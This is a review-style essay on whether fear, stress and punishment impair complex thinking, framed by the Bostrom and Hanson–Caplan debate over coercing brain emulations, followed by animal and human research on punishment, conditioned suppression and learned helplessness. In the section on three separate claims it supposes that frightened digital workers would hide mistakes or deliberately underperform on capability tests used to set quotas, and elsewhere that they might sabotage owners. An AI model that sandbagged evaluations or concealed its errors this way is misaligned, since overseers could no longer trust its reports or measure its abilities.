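# Effects of fear, stress and punishment on complex cognitive performance

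## Why ask whether fear makes minds work worse?

Fear, stress and punishment change how people and animals think as well as what they do. Psychologists have studied these changes for more than a century, at first mostly in laboratory animals and later in students, soldiers and office workers. Their findings bear on whether someone who had complete control over a worker, and cared only about output, would gain anything by frightening that worker.

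In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) raised a version of this question about artificial minds that do economic work. He mainly had in mind brain emulations, which do not exist yet. These would be computer programs that copy a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. In his scenario, many such minds compete for work under little regulation, and their owners can adjust the minds' moods directly, by the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. An emulation's living conditions would then be a poor guide to how it felt. Owners who wanted the highest return would choose the mood in which it did the most work.

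Bostrom claimed only that nobody knows which mood makes a mind most productive. Most people today say that they are fairly happy (the average in worldwide surveys is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4), but Bostrom thought this was weak evidence that cheerfulness helps a mind to function. A temperament that suited hunter-gatherers might not suit an edited mind in a data centre. Cheerfulness may also have spread among our ancestors because it advertised good health and good standing, rather than because it improved their work. If glad people waste energy on creative leaps their employers do not want, the most productive attitude in most jobs could be "a sullen or anxious fixation" on finishing the job without mistakes. It could equally be "joyful eagerness", in which case emulations might live very well. Bostrom added that more advanced agents might function without either pleasure or pain.

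Pain is probably a stronger motive than pleasure in humans, and Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain why in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal or mating gains it anything comparable. Natural selection would therefore have favoured pains that motivate more strongly, second for second, than pleasures do. The designer of an artificial mind, however, could make its pleasures as strong as the worst pains. Its owner would then not need pain to get a strong motive, and the choice between pain and pleasure would depend on how each affects the quality of the work.

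### The dispute between Hanson and Caplan

In 2016 the economist Robin Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". Hanson expected most ems to work long hours for little more than the cost of running them, but thought that employers would rarely use pain to drive them. Employers today almost never use pain in advanced industrial jobs, and Hanson took this as a sign that it does not motivate such workers well. His colleague Bryan Caplan (2016) replied in a review that June that free workers would quit if employers hurt them. Slaves cannot quit, and neither could Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly while fearing execution if they failed.

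Caplan is right that, because modern office workers can quit, the absence of beatings in offices doesn't show how beatings would affect people who couldn't leave. The Soviet bomb is much weaker evidence, because it is a single case, the scientists had stolen American designs to work from, and there was no comparable Soviet programme without the threats.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the slaves of Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany were not known for high productivity, and that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour. Employers who want workers to create, think carefully or take the initiative mostly look for other motives. Hanson thought the few hundred most productive people alive would be the best guide to ems, and he asked who would expect torture to make such people more productive in the long run. Caplan answered later in June, "If they're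 not free to quit, I think exactly that." He attributed the camps' low output to their purpose, which was to crush enemies.

Caplan's better argument is that copying would tell owners much more about how much a worker can produce. Slave owners in the past often mixed threats with rewards, and Caplan thinks they did so because they could not tell how much each slave was able to produce. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of the workforce. In July Caplan wrote that an owner could make a few dozen copies of an em, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, see what they accomplish, and then threaten every copy with horrible pain for doing less. If the quotas were accurate, workers could always meet them, so the owner would seldom have to carry out the threat.

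Caplan also expected owners to choose docile people to copy, because docile slaves are more profitable when owners need not spend resources on torturing and scaring them. This conflicts somewhat with the prediction of heavy threats, since the more docile the slaves are, the fewer threats their owners need. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, and so regards the scenario as a great outcome for humanity. Hanson doubted that docility is profitable. *The Future of Slavery* reported that docility belongs to a cluster of passive traits most strongly associated with neuroticism, and that neurotic people are less productive. *Caplan Audits Age of Em* added that Hanson had searched the research on productivity and found nothing to suggest that "robot-like" workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs.

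Hanson's *Oarsman Pay Parable* is the fullest reply. It starts with a galley whose boss can watch every rower. Whipping the slack ones works, and so would fining them. If the boss can see only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he learns only how long the voyage took, chance events affect that time far more than any one rower's effort does, so a rower gains little by pulling harder, however severe the penalty.

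Hanson then considered what workers know that their bosses do not. A boss who does not know how strong each rower is must allow some slack, or else punish people for failing to do the impossible. A captain who chooses a route by the weather and the risk of pirates has far more knowledge that the owner cannot check, and the owner has to pay him to use it well. Economists call the worker's gain an information rent. Caplan's test copies would reveal an em's permanent, general abilities, but Hanson argued that in complex jobs most of these rents come from knowledge of the particular situation. In a reader comment on Caplan's July post, Peter McCluskey saw a further obstacle in the speed of ems, which would run so much faster than humans that an owner who checked on them once a day would be checking about once every three or four years of the ems' own time.

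Resentful workers look for hidden ways to do damage. The *Oarsman Pay Parable* also says that when workers expect to be hurt, the stress may make it "harder for them to think clearly."

Only these last two points count against threats in particular. Noisy measurement weakens bonuses as much as beatings, as Hanson acknowledged, and owners have to pay for private knowledge under any scheme. If fear didn't impair workers' thinking or honesty, poor measurement would be a reason to measure better, but not to treat workers kindly. The case against threats therefore depends heavily on a psychological claim that Hanson covered in one sentence.

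The history of slavery cannot settle whether fear makes minds work worse. Hanson conceded that plantation slaves plausibly produced more under threat of pain, and noted that owners used milder methods with household slaves and in complex jobs, where motivation and judgement mattered more. Caplan explained the milder treatment differently: owners felt sympathy for the domestic slaves they saw every day, and could not tell how much artisan and city slaves were able to produce. Both of Caplan's explanations could hold even if fear does not impair thinking. The plantation example is also uncertain. After reading a collection of slave owners' advice on management, Hanson wrote in *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* that most threats of pain in the American South seemed to have enforced rules on matters such as travel, marriage, food and dress, rather than harder work. A better test is an experiment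 that varies the threat while keeping the task and scoring the same.

### Three separate claims

The case against frightening a worker combines three claims. A person could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

The claim about learning is that punishment does not specify what to do instead. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) describes the behaviours that avoid a punishment as "unspecified and diffuse". A rat that gets a shock for pressing a lever can avoid the shock by grooming, exploring or sitting still. That is good enough if the only aim is to stop the pressing, but it is little help to a programmer whose code could go wrong in many ways and right in only a few. The limit comes from how much information the signal carries, so it should apply to artificial learners as well as to animals.

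The claim about thinking is that the state of fear degrades it, even in a worker who knows exactly what to do. This is the claim in Hanson's one sentence. It depends on how a mind works inside, so results from rats and students may carry over to a faithful copy of a human brain and fail to carry over to a mind of another design. (The digital workers in use today are language models, which sometimes appear frustrated or anxious when they struggle with a task, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).)

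The claim about honesty is that frightened workers hide information, especially their own mistakes, from anyone who can punish them. Their thinking may be excellent, but other people make harmful decisions because they lack the facts. Caplan's scheme looks vulnerable to this, because an em that knows its test result will become the quota for every later copy has some reason to underperform, and identical copies might all think of this.

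The remedies also differ. An owner could fix the learning problem by adding clear instructions while keeping the threats. But instructions would not help a worker who was too frightened to follow them well, or stop one who had decided to hide a fault.

### What the terms mean

In psychology, punishment is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows less frequent. The term implies no moral judgement. A parking fine is a punishment only if it makes the driver park in that street less often, however annoying the fine is.

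Unlike punishment, negative reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent, because the behaviour ends or prevents something unpleasant. For example, a car chimes until the driver fastens the seat belt, and the driver learns to fasten it sooner. Much of what Caplan describes is negative reinforcement, since the em works to prevent pain. The objection that punishment doesn't specify the right action is weaker in such cases, provided the owner can say exactly what performance would prevent the pain.

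Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing how likely the unpleasant event is if the animal acts with how likely it is if the animal does not. The difference is the contingency. If acting makes the event more likely, the event can punish the action. If acting makes it less likely, avoiding the event can reinforce the action. If acting makes no difference, the animal can still learn which signals come before the event, and it comes to fear them.

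Fear is the state produced by a threat or a signal of one. Someone once bitten by a dog may stiffen at the sound of barking, whatever they are doing. Punishment reduces the action that brought it on, while fear also interrupts behaviour unrelated to the threat. In practice, punishing is likely to have both effects to some degree. Aversive motivation is any use of pain, fear, loss or the threat of them to get an agent to act.

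Stress is a broader term than fear and refers to the bodily and mental response to a threat or demand. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* cites a definition under which people are stressed when they judge that a situation exceeds their resources and endangers their wellbeing. Acute stress lasts minutes to hours, as during an important exam. Chronic stress continues or recurs over weeks, months or years, as it may for someone caring for a sick parent.

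Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and changes information while using it. Someone adding up a restaurant bill in their head uses it to remember the running total while adding the next price. Working memory is also one of the executive functions, the abilities that direct thought towards a goal. *Acute Stress Attenuates Cognitive Flexibility in Males Only* gives the usual list of working memory, inhibition (overriding a habit) and cognitive flexibility (switching between rules or tasks). A British driver in France needs working memory to remember the next two turnings, inhibition to avoid drifting to the left, and cognitive flexibility to switch back to driving on the left on the way home.

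### How to read an effect size

Researchers often report the difference between two groups as an effect size, written d. They subtract one group's average from the other's and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. (A close relative, g, includes a correction for small samples.) Suppose that unstressed people average 50 points on a memory test, with a standard deviation of 10, and that stressed people average 48. Then

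d = (48 − 50) / 10 = −0.20.

If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average stressed person scores at about the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group, compared with the 50th if stress had no effect. If one person is picked at random from each group, the stressed person will have the higher score about 44% of the time. The two groups' scores overlap almost completely.

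By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these labels are arbitrary, citing a programme that reliably reduced suicides with a d of only 0.1. A d value also doesn't show how much performance is lost. In the memory test above, a d of −0.20 means a loss of two points out of 50, or 4%. If the standard deviation were 2 points instead of 10, the same d would mean a loss of less than 1%.

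Bostrom's owner would need to know the loss in those plainer units and weigh it against any extra effort the fear produced. If a threat made people work 10% more hours but cut the value of each hour by 4%, total output would still rise by about 5.6%.

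## What does punishment teach, and what does it leave untaught?

Early experiments suggested that punishment teaches very little. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike had assumed that punishment weakens an action as much as reward strengthens it, but his own results changed his mind. He wrote that rewarding a response always strengthened it, while "punishing it weakened it little or not at all" (quoted in Church, 1963). His punishments were mild, however. As William Estes pointed out in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (1967), most consisted only of telling the learner that an answer was wrong.

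### How long does the effect last?

In 1938 B. F. Skinner reported an experiment on eight rats that had learned to press a lever for food. He stopped the food for all eight. For four of them, he also made the lever jerk back and slap their paws at every press during the first ten minutes. These rats pressed much less while the slaps lasted, but by the end of the second day they had caught up, with about as many total presses as the other four.

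Estes tried electric shocks, which are far more unpleasant. In an experiment from his 1944 monograph, rats could earn food by pressing at most once every four minutes. Some practiced for one hour and others for five. For the next forty minutes, he withheld the food and shocked both groups for every press. A comparison group with one hour of practice also stopped getting food but received no shocks. On each of the next four days, all the rats spent an hour in the box with neither food nor shock.

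The shocked rats with one hour of practice pressed less at first, then climbed back to the comparison group's rate. Those with five hours of practice climbed above it, but this may only reflect their longer training, because the experiment had no unshocked group with five hours of practice. The recovery of the one-hour rats is stronger evidence that the shocks did not erase what they had learned, since otherwise they should have stayed below the comparison group.

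Stronger punishment can suppress behaviour for much longer. Solomon (1964) ordered results from rats, cats and dogs by shock strength. At about 0.1 milliamps, an animal notices the shock and may even respond more. As the current rises towards 4 milliamps, the suppression is first temporary, then partial but lasting, and finally complete. In *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962), hungry rats stopped pressing for two weeks after punishment. Only one of four started again when the experimenters withheld food for 47 and then 71 hours.

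Nathan Azrin and William Holz suggested in 1966 that Estes's rats had treated the shock as a signal. The shocks had begun when the food stopped, so the rats might have taken the end of the shocks as a sign that the food was back. Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* by varying when the shocks came relative to the loss of food. Rats first shocked after the food had stopped showed some sign of using the shocks as a signal, but all the other changes in pressing seemed to come from the shock's unpleasantness. Shahan and colleagues accept that punishment often has only temporary effects, but they deny that this makes it a different kind of process from reward, since pressing for food also fades once the food stops.

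### Conditioned suppression

Fear can stop an animal from working even when its work has nothing to do with the threat. Estes and Skinner showed this in 1941, in an experiment that Annau (1960) describes in *The Effects of the Intensity of the Unconditioned Stimulus*. Twenty-four rats pressed a lever for food in daily one-hour sessions. Twice in each session, a tone sounded for three minutes and ended with a shock, whatever the rat did. At first the tone did not affect their pressing, but after several days they almost stopped pressing while it sounded.

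This drop in rewarded behaviour during a signal of coming pain is conditioned suppression. Researchers usually measure it with a ratio that the psychologist Leon Kamin used:

suppression ratio = B / (A + B),

where A is the number of responses in a period just before the signal and B is the number during an equally long period of the signal. A rat that presses 30 times in the three minutes before a tone and 10 times during it has a ratio of 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. A ratio of 0 means that the rat stopped completely, and 0.5 means that the signal had no effect. The scale is easy to misread. A ratio of 0.25 is halfway between those two values, but this rat's pressing fell by two thirds.

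Annau used the ratio to compare five shock strengths. Stronger shocks made rats suppress sooner, and the suppression lasted longer after the shocks ended. The weakest shocks had no effect. At the second-weakest strength, 0.49 milliamps, the rats typically suppressed a good deal and then partly recovered while the shocks continued.

Estes used conditioned suppression to explain punishment. A rat shocked for pressing a lever may come to fear the lever and the box, and it could stop pressing out of fear without learning anything about its own actions. To test this, he punished rats for ten minutes, then returned some of them to the box for two hours with the lever removed, so that they could get used to the box again but not practise pressing. When he put the lever back, these rats recovered much faster than the others. Shocks that came regardless of what a rat did suppressed pressing in much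 the same way, though such uncontrollable shocks can have further effects.

Fear only partly explains why punished animals stop responding. If an experimenter gives a rat two levers and punishes presses on only one with a shock, fear reduces pressing on both, while a rat that has learned which lever brings the shock avoids only that one. According to Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues, fear has most of its effect early in training. It then fades, because a rat that has stopped pressing the punished lever gets no more shocks.

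The effect of a frightening signal also depends on why the animal is working. Estes cites experiments in which a signal of shock slowed animals working for food but sped up animals working to avoid shocks. Caplan's ems would be in the second situation, and these results give no reason to expect that fear would slow them down, at least on a task as simple as pressing a lever.

### What makes punishment effective

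In their 1966 review, Azrin and Holz described the conditions under which punishment works best, drawing heavily on their own experiments with pigeons. A strong enough shock could completely stop a response that still earned food. Starting with strong shocks also helped. Pigeons whose shocks grew gradually kept pecking at intensities that would have stopped them at once if used from the beginning. Punishment worked best when it followed the response immediately, and when it followed every response rather than only some. A fairly mild punishment could eliminate a response if the animal had another, unpunished way to earn the same reward.

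An alternative reward can help animals give up a punished behaviour even when that behaviour produces a drug. Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014), in *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, shocked rats on a random half of the times they worked for cocaine. Rats that could also get sugar water by poking their noses into a slot generally gave up the punished behaviour more readily. Some rats with a long history of cocaine use continued anyway.

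An employer would struggle to meet most of these conditions in skilled work. A supervisor may discover a programmer's mistake months later, and will never notice some mistakes at all. The easiest condition to meet is giving workers an unpunished way to earn the reward, and an employer who does so is already relying partly on reward.

### What takes the place of the punished action

Suppose a task has ten possible solutions, all equally likely to be the right one. If a worker tries one and gets a shock for being wrong, nine possibilities remain, and the worker has gained log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits of information. If the worker instead gets a reward for being right, the gain is log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, and the worker can stop searching.

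This comparison makes punishment look worse than it is. If a worker gets a shock for every wrong attempt and nothing for the right one, the absence of a shock is as informative as a reward would have been. Punishment carries little information here because wrong solutions outnumber right ones, so most attempts produce the less informative result. The same is true of a computer program that learns from penalties. Pain adds a reason to stop trying before finding the answer, because a worker who attempts nothing gets no shocks.

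Researchers long neglected what animals do instead of the punished action. Dunham (1971) complained that they usually inferred a replacement behaviour from the disappearance of the punished one, without measuring it. When researchers measure the replacement, it may be no improvement. In *Punishment of an alternative behavior generates resurgence* (2018), Fontes and colleagues taught rats to press a lever for food, then stopped rewarding presses and taught them to poke their noses into a slot instead. Punishing the nose pokes brought back the lever pressing.

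In avoidance learning, by contrast, the experimenter chooses the action that prevents the pain. In a procedure that the psychologist Murray Sidman published in 1953, a rat gets brief shocks at regular intervals, and each lever press postpones the next shock. Rats can learn to press steadily and so avoid most of the shocks. Punished behaviour often returns soon after the punishment ends, but avoidance fades slowly, partly because an animal that keeps pressing has no chance to discover that the shocks have stopped.

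Threats can therefore produce specific actions as well as prevent them. But Estes noted that in many situations animals are very slow to learn to avoid shocks, even shocks that would quickly suppress a punished response. He also noted that punishing an animal for something it does to avoid pain often fails to stop the behavior and may increase it. If people behave similarly, an employer could have trouble using punishment to stop workers who cover up mistakes because they fear punishment.

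### Does punishment have side effects?

Sidman later became the best-known critic of punishment among behavioural psychologists. In his 1989 book *Coercion and Its Fallout*, he argued that the effects of punishment are temporary and that people try to escape or avoid those who punish them, because being near them becomes unpleasant. In his view, punishment also provokes aggression and leads to countercontrol, in which people find ways to control or hurt whoever punishes them, as workers might by sabotaging a machine.

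Experiments support parts of this. In *Motivational Aspects of Escape from Punishment*, Azrin, Hake and colleagues (1965) let subjects escape punishment by making a different response. The stronger the punishment, the less often subjects made the punished response and the more often they escaped. Caplan's slaves cannot quit, which would be the most direct escape, but they can escape in other ways, such as doing less or hiding from inspection.

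The evidence on aggression is mixed, because pain can provoke aggression but punishing that aggression can still suppress it. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which painful tail pinches made paired rats fight. The rats fought less when the experimenters shocked them for fighting, with no sign that the extra pain made them more aggressive.

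Fontes and Shahan (2021) reviewed each of Sidman's claims in *Punishment and its putative fallout*. They thought his concerns were reasonable, but found no strong evidence that these problems are inevitable, long-lasting or unique to punishment. *Contingent Electric Skin Shock*, a paper that defends using shocks to treat severe problem behaviour, cites this reappraisal against Sidman. This somewhat overstates their findings, because a lack of strong evidence for side effects does not establish that they are rare, and Fontes and Shahan called for more research. Countercontrol is especially hard to study in animals. Rats cannot sabotage an experiment or lie to the experimenter, so they are a poor guide to what a resentful human, or a copy of one, would do.

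### Finding out which action is to blame

In tests on rats and people, Philip Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Gavan McNally and their colleagues at the University of New South Wales have found little support for the idea that punishment fails to change behaviour because it does not hurt enough.

The 2019 study *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* gave 48 rats two levers that produced food, then made one of them sometimes produce a shock as well. Fifteen rats learned to avoid the dangerous lever. The other 33 pressed both levers somewhat less but never clearly preferred the safe one. Both groups reduced their pressing about equally during a signal of shock, so the 33 were just as afraid. The experimenters had also raised the shocks more steeply for these rats during training, but the difference between the groups remained. According to the study, the most probable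 explanation is that the 33 failed to link pressing the lever with the shock.

The researchers then turned the task into a computer game, Planets and Pirates. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (2021), 135 people earned points by clicking on two planets. Each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After six minutes, clicks on one planet began to attract a pirate ship 20% of the time, and each attack took 20% of the player's points. On average, a click on that planet then gained 50 points and lost 4% of the player's total. Ignoring a shield that players could sometimes buy, the planet was a losing choice for anyone with more than 1,250 points.

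Forty-three players learned to avoid the planet that attracted the attacking ships. The other 92 kept clicking both planets about equally often. They disliked the attacks as much as the successful players did, clicked about as fast, and knew which type of ship would attack them, but they had not worked out which planet attracted it.

Telling players which planet was responsible for the pirates helped most of those who were not already avoiding it. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which 404 people played the game. After three rounds with pirates, the researchers told everyone which planet was responsible and checked with a quiz that they had understood. By then, 104 players were already avoiding it. Of the other 300, 191 switched almost completely to the safe planet once they knew. The remaining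 109, whom the researchers call "compulsive", largely continued as before.

The 2023 experiments also varied the delay, frequency and severity of punishment. Delaying the ship by up to three seconds after a click made no clear difference, which suggests that people can tolerate at least short gaps between an action and its consequence. Frequency mattered more than delay. In one experiment, some players had a 10% chance per click of losing 40% of their points, while others had a 40% chance of losing 10%. The average loss per click was the same, but players avoided the frequent, mild punishment more.

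Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, repeated the game with 267 people from 24 countries. Seventy learned from experience, 126 changed only after the explanation, and 71, the compulsive players, did not substantially change even then. Players in all three groups disliked the attacks about equally. Most of the 128 who played again six months later fell into the same group as before. The compulsive players accurately reported what they had been doing and described it as the best strategy, so they were not clicking out of habit. They had learned something from the explanation but had not used it to form a new plan.

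Habit may matter more in other settings. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* linked continued cocaine use under punishment to habits the rats could not adjust. The players in the game also risked only points and, at most, a small cash bonus. People in real danger might search harder for the cause, although the rats received real shocks and most still failed to find it.

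For an owner who wants fewer mistakes, these results favour explaining a mistake over punishing it more severely. They also raise a problem for Caplan's scheme of terrible threats that are rarely carried out, because people learned least from rare punishments. Caplan could reply that his ems would know the rule from the start, but knowing it early may help little when punishment is rare. In *Early contingency information enhances human punishment sensitivity when punishment is frequent*, 195 people received the explanation either before or after they had experienced the attacks. Early information helped when 40% of clicks on the bad planet attracted pirates, but did little when only 10% did. However, a quota enforced by torture is much harder to ignore than occasional pirate attacks in an experiment.

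### The flight instructors

Punishment can also mislead the person who uses it. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* lists reinforcement of the punisher's own behaviour as a possible side effect. For example, if a parent shouts and the noise stops, the parent becomes more likely to shout next time. This can happen even when the punishment didn't cause the improvement.

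The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled telling flight instructors in the Israeli air force that praising good performance works better than punishing mistakes. An experienced instructor objected that cadets he praised for a good manoeuvre usually did worse on the next attempt, while those he screamed at for a bad one usually did better. Kahneman realised that both patterns would occur whatever the instructor said.

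A landing depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as a gust of wind. An unusually bad landing normally involves some bad luck, which is unlikely to be as bad next time. This is regression to the mean. If landings have the same average and spread each time, and each one's correlation with the next is r, then

expected next score = r × current score,

with scores in standard deviations above or below the average. Suppose that r is 0.5 and a cadet's landing is 2 standard deviations below average. The next one will on average be 0.5 × (−2) = −1, or 1 standard deviation below average. In the same way, a landing 2 standard deviations above average will on average come before one that is only 1 above. If the scores follow a bell curve, the cadet will improve on the bad landing about 88% of the time without any help from the instructor.

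Now suppose that shouting makes the next landing half a standard deviation worse than it would otherwise have been. After a very bad landing of −2, the next would average −1.5, and the cadet would still improve about 72% of the time. Shouting would still seem to the instructor to work. To find out whether it did, he would have to keep quiet after a random half of the bad landings and compare the next landings in the two groups.

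## What happens when punishment cannot be controlled?

A rat that gets a shock for pressing a lever can avoid further shocks by not pressing it. When nothing an animal does affects the pain, it may later fail to escape even pain that it could easily end.

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes an accidental discovery made in the 1960s in Richard Solomon's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Two graduate students, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, had been giving dogs shocks that followed a tone, and the dogs could do nothing about them. When the students later put the dogs in a different box, where they could end a shock by jumping over a barrier, most of the dogs never learned to jump.

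Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, repeated the procedure without the tone. They strapped dogs into a hammock and gave them 64 shocks of five seconds each. A day later, each dog had ten trials in the box with the barrier. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock began and lasted until the dog jumped or the trial ended. Five of the eight dogs never escaped a shock, compared with one of eight that had not been in the hammock. The dogs that had been shocked in the hammock ran about at first, but soon stopped moving and waited for each shock to end.

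A 40% stronger shock in the box did not bring the dogs' performance back to normal, which suggests that they had not just got used to shocks. They might also have learned some movement in the hammock that eased the pain and later got in the way of jumping. To test this, Overmier and Seligman paralysed some dogs with the drug curare during the first shocks, so that they could not move. These dogs still did badly the next day, while dogs given the drug without the shocks did not.

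### The triadic design

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) tested whether lack of control was responsible. One group of dogs could end each shock in the harness by pressing a panel with their heads. A second group got the same number of shocks, each lasting as long as the first group's average on that trial, but pressing their panels did nothing. A third group got no shocks. This arrangement is called the triadic design. The next day, all three groups had ten trials in the box with the barrier.

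| Treatment in the harness | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Escapable shock | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Inescapable shock | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The first two groups received the same amount of shock, so the shock alone cannot explain the difference between them. Seligman and Maier had excluded two dogs from the first group for failing to learn to use the panel, and such dogs might also have done badly in the box. One of them later escaped normally, and the other was too ill to test. Even if both had failed, the failures would have been 2 of 10 dogs with control, compared with 6 of 8 without it.

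The failure to escape after uncontrollable pain became known as learned helplessness. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, reported that about two thirds of some 150 dogs became helpless after inescapable shock, while the rest seemed completely normal. The proportion may be much lower in mice, for which *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD* cites a figure of 22%. After inescapable shock, rats still learned easy responses, such as pressing a lever once, but failed if they had to press it three times.

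Helpless dogs sometimes jumped the barrier and escaped the shock, but then sat through the next one. A single success usually taught an ordinary dog to keep jumping, but a helpless dog needed more training. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) relieved the helplessness by repeatedly forcing dogs to make the response that ended the shock.

Seligman and Maier also found a way to prevent helplessness. They let nine dogs escape shocks in the box on one day, gave them inescapable shocks in the harness on the next, and put them back in the box on the third. These dogs still escaped about as well as dogs that had never had inescapable shocks. Baratta and colleagues call this protection immunisation. Dogs whose first shocks in the box were inescapable were not protected. In the harness, the immunised dogs had also pressed the useless panels more often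 than dogs with no earlier experience of control.

### What counts as control

Control depends on the contingency between an action and an outcome:

contingency = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action),

where P(outcome | action) is the probability of the outcome if the animal acts. Maier and Seligman say that an animal has control if these two probabilities differ for anything it could do.

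Suppose a shock stops within five seconds 90% of the time if a rat turns a wheel, and 20% of the time if it does not. The contingency is the difference, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the rat has a good deal of control. If the shock stops within five seconds 40% of the time either way, the contingency is 0 and the rat has no control. The shock will still often stop soon after the rat turns the wheel. To learn that turning the wheel has no effect, the rat must also notice how often the shock stops when it does not turn the wheel.

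Seligman and Maier thought their dogs had learned that nothing they tried in the harness affected the shock, and that the dogs expected the same in the box. The dogs therefore had less reason to try to escape. If one did escape, it also had more trouble learning that its jump had ended the shock.

### Noise and unsolvable problems

Experiments on people have mostly replaced shocks with noise or frustrating puzzles. Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, played a loud tone to students and told them they could do something to stop it. Pressing a button stopped the tone for some students but did nothing for others. Both groups, and a third that had skipped the button, then tried to stop the tone by sliding a knob to the correct side of a box. Students whose button had done nothing failed on more than half of the trials, compared with 13% for those whose button had worked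 and 11% for the third group.

Hiroto did not match the amount of noise the two groups heard. The students without control heard five seconds of it on every trial, while those with control heard 1.4 seconds on average. Both groups rated the noise about equally unpleasant, but the longer exposure could still have affected the students without control.

Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, matched the noise across groups and tested whether the effect would spread to mental work. In four experiments, 96 students began with either noise or a guessing problem in which they had to find the feature that made a pattern "correct". In the unsolvable version, the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" from a fixed list, whatever the student chose. Afterwards the students either tried to stop a noise with a knob or solved 20 anagrams, all scrambled in the same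 order.

Students did worse at anagrams after hearing inescapable noise, and unsolvable problems made them worse at stopping noise. In a similar experiment that Maier and Seligman describe, students who were not depressed and had heard inescapable noise needed an average of 6.9 correct anagrams in a row before they saw the pattern, compared with 4.5 for those who had heard escapable noise and 3.7 for those who had heard none.

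These results suggest that uncontrollable events can impair thinking, but the evidence is weaker than it is for dogs. Hiroto and Seligman had only eight students in each group. Three unsolvable problems did not significantly affect later performance on anagrams, and the effect became significant only when Hiroto and Seligman repeated the experiment with four. Students in the different groups also reported trying equally hard, which fits poorly with the idea that they had given up. And because the students knew that both tasks belonged to one experiment, it was unclear whether the effect would persist outside the laboratory.

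Not all later experiments have found a clear effect in people. One reason may be that people look for explanations of their failures. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976), depressed students did much better when they blamed the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, note that someone who feels helpless in one setting may not in another. An employee who blames an unfair manager might work well for a different one.

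### How the theory was reversed

The original theory, that animals learn their actions are useless, could not easily explain why helplessness wore off so quickly. Overmier and Seligman's dogs did badly one day after the inescapable shocks, but dogs first tested after two, three or six days behaved normally. Some dogs stayed helpless for longer. Five of the six helpless dogs in the triadic experiment still failed a week later, but they had already failed once in the same box, which may have prolonged the effect. Several sessions of inescapable shock also produced helplessness that lasted at least a week.

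Inescapable shock also had effects that had little to do with escaping. Rats ate less, slept badly, avoided other rats and became more fearful. Baratta and colleagues now think the original theory had the explanation backwards. In their account, prolonged pain produces passivity and fear without any learning. An animal that can control the shock learns that it has control, and this learning prevents the passivity and fear.

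The evidence comes mainly from rats that receive shocks to the tail. One rat can end each shock by turning a wheel, while a second gets the same shocks but its wheel does nothing. Inescapable shocks strongly activate the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem that sends the chemical serotonin to areas involved in fear and flight. The cells then stay oversensitive for a few days, about as long as the helplessness lasts. If experimenters block the activity of these cells, either during the shocks or during the later test, the rats do not become helpless. If experimenters instead activate the cells with a drug and give no shocks, the rats behave as if they had received inescapable ones.

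The brain signals that excite the dorsal raphe nucleus are equally strong whether or not a rat can escape the shocks. But when the rat has control, the medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, sends signals that quieten the dorsal raphe nucleus. When experimenters switched off the prefrontal region in rats that could end the shocks by turning a wheel, the rats still learned to do so, but later they were as impaired as rats without control. When experimenters instead activated the region during inescapable shocks, the rats later escaped normally.

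This also explains immunisation. Experiencing control changes the connection between the two regions, so that later shocks activate it even if the rat cannot escape them. Rats that were able to control shocks at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later. Control over shocks also protected rats against the effects of defeat by another rat.

The new account may not explain every result. Maier and Seligman describe pigeons that got free food whatever they did and were then slower to learn how to earn it. Free food is not a painful stressor, so animals may also learn that their actions have no effect, much as the original theory proposed.

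Control does not always protect, either. Nearly all the early work used male rats. Female rats learned to turn the wheel just as well, but later did as badly as if they'd had no control. They seemed to learn the response as a habit, using a different brain circuit from the one that tracks whether an action works. When experimenters switched off the habit circuit, control protected the females too.

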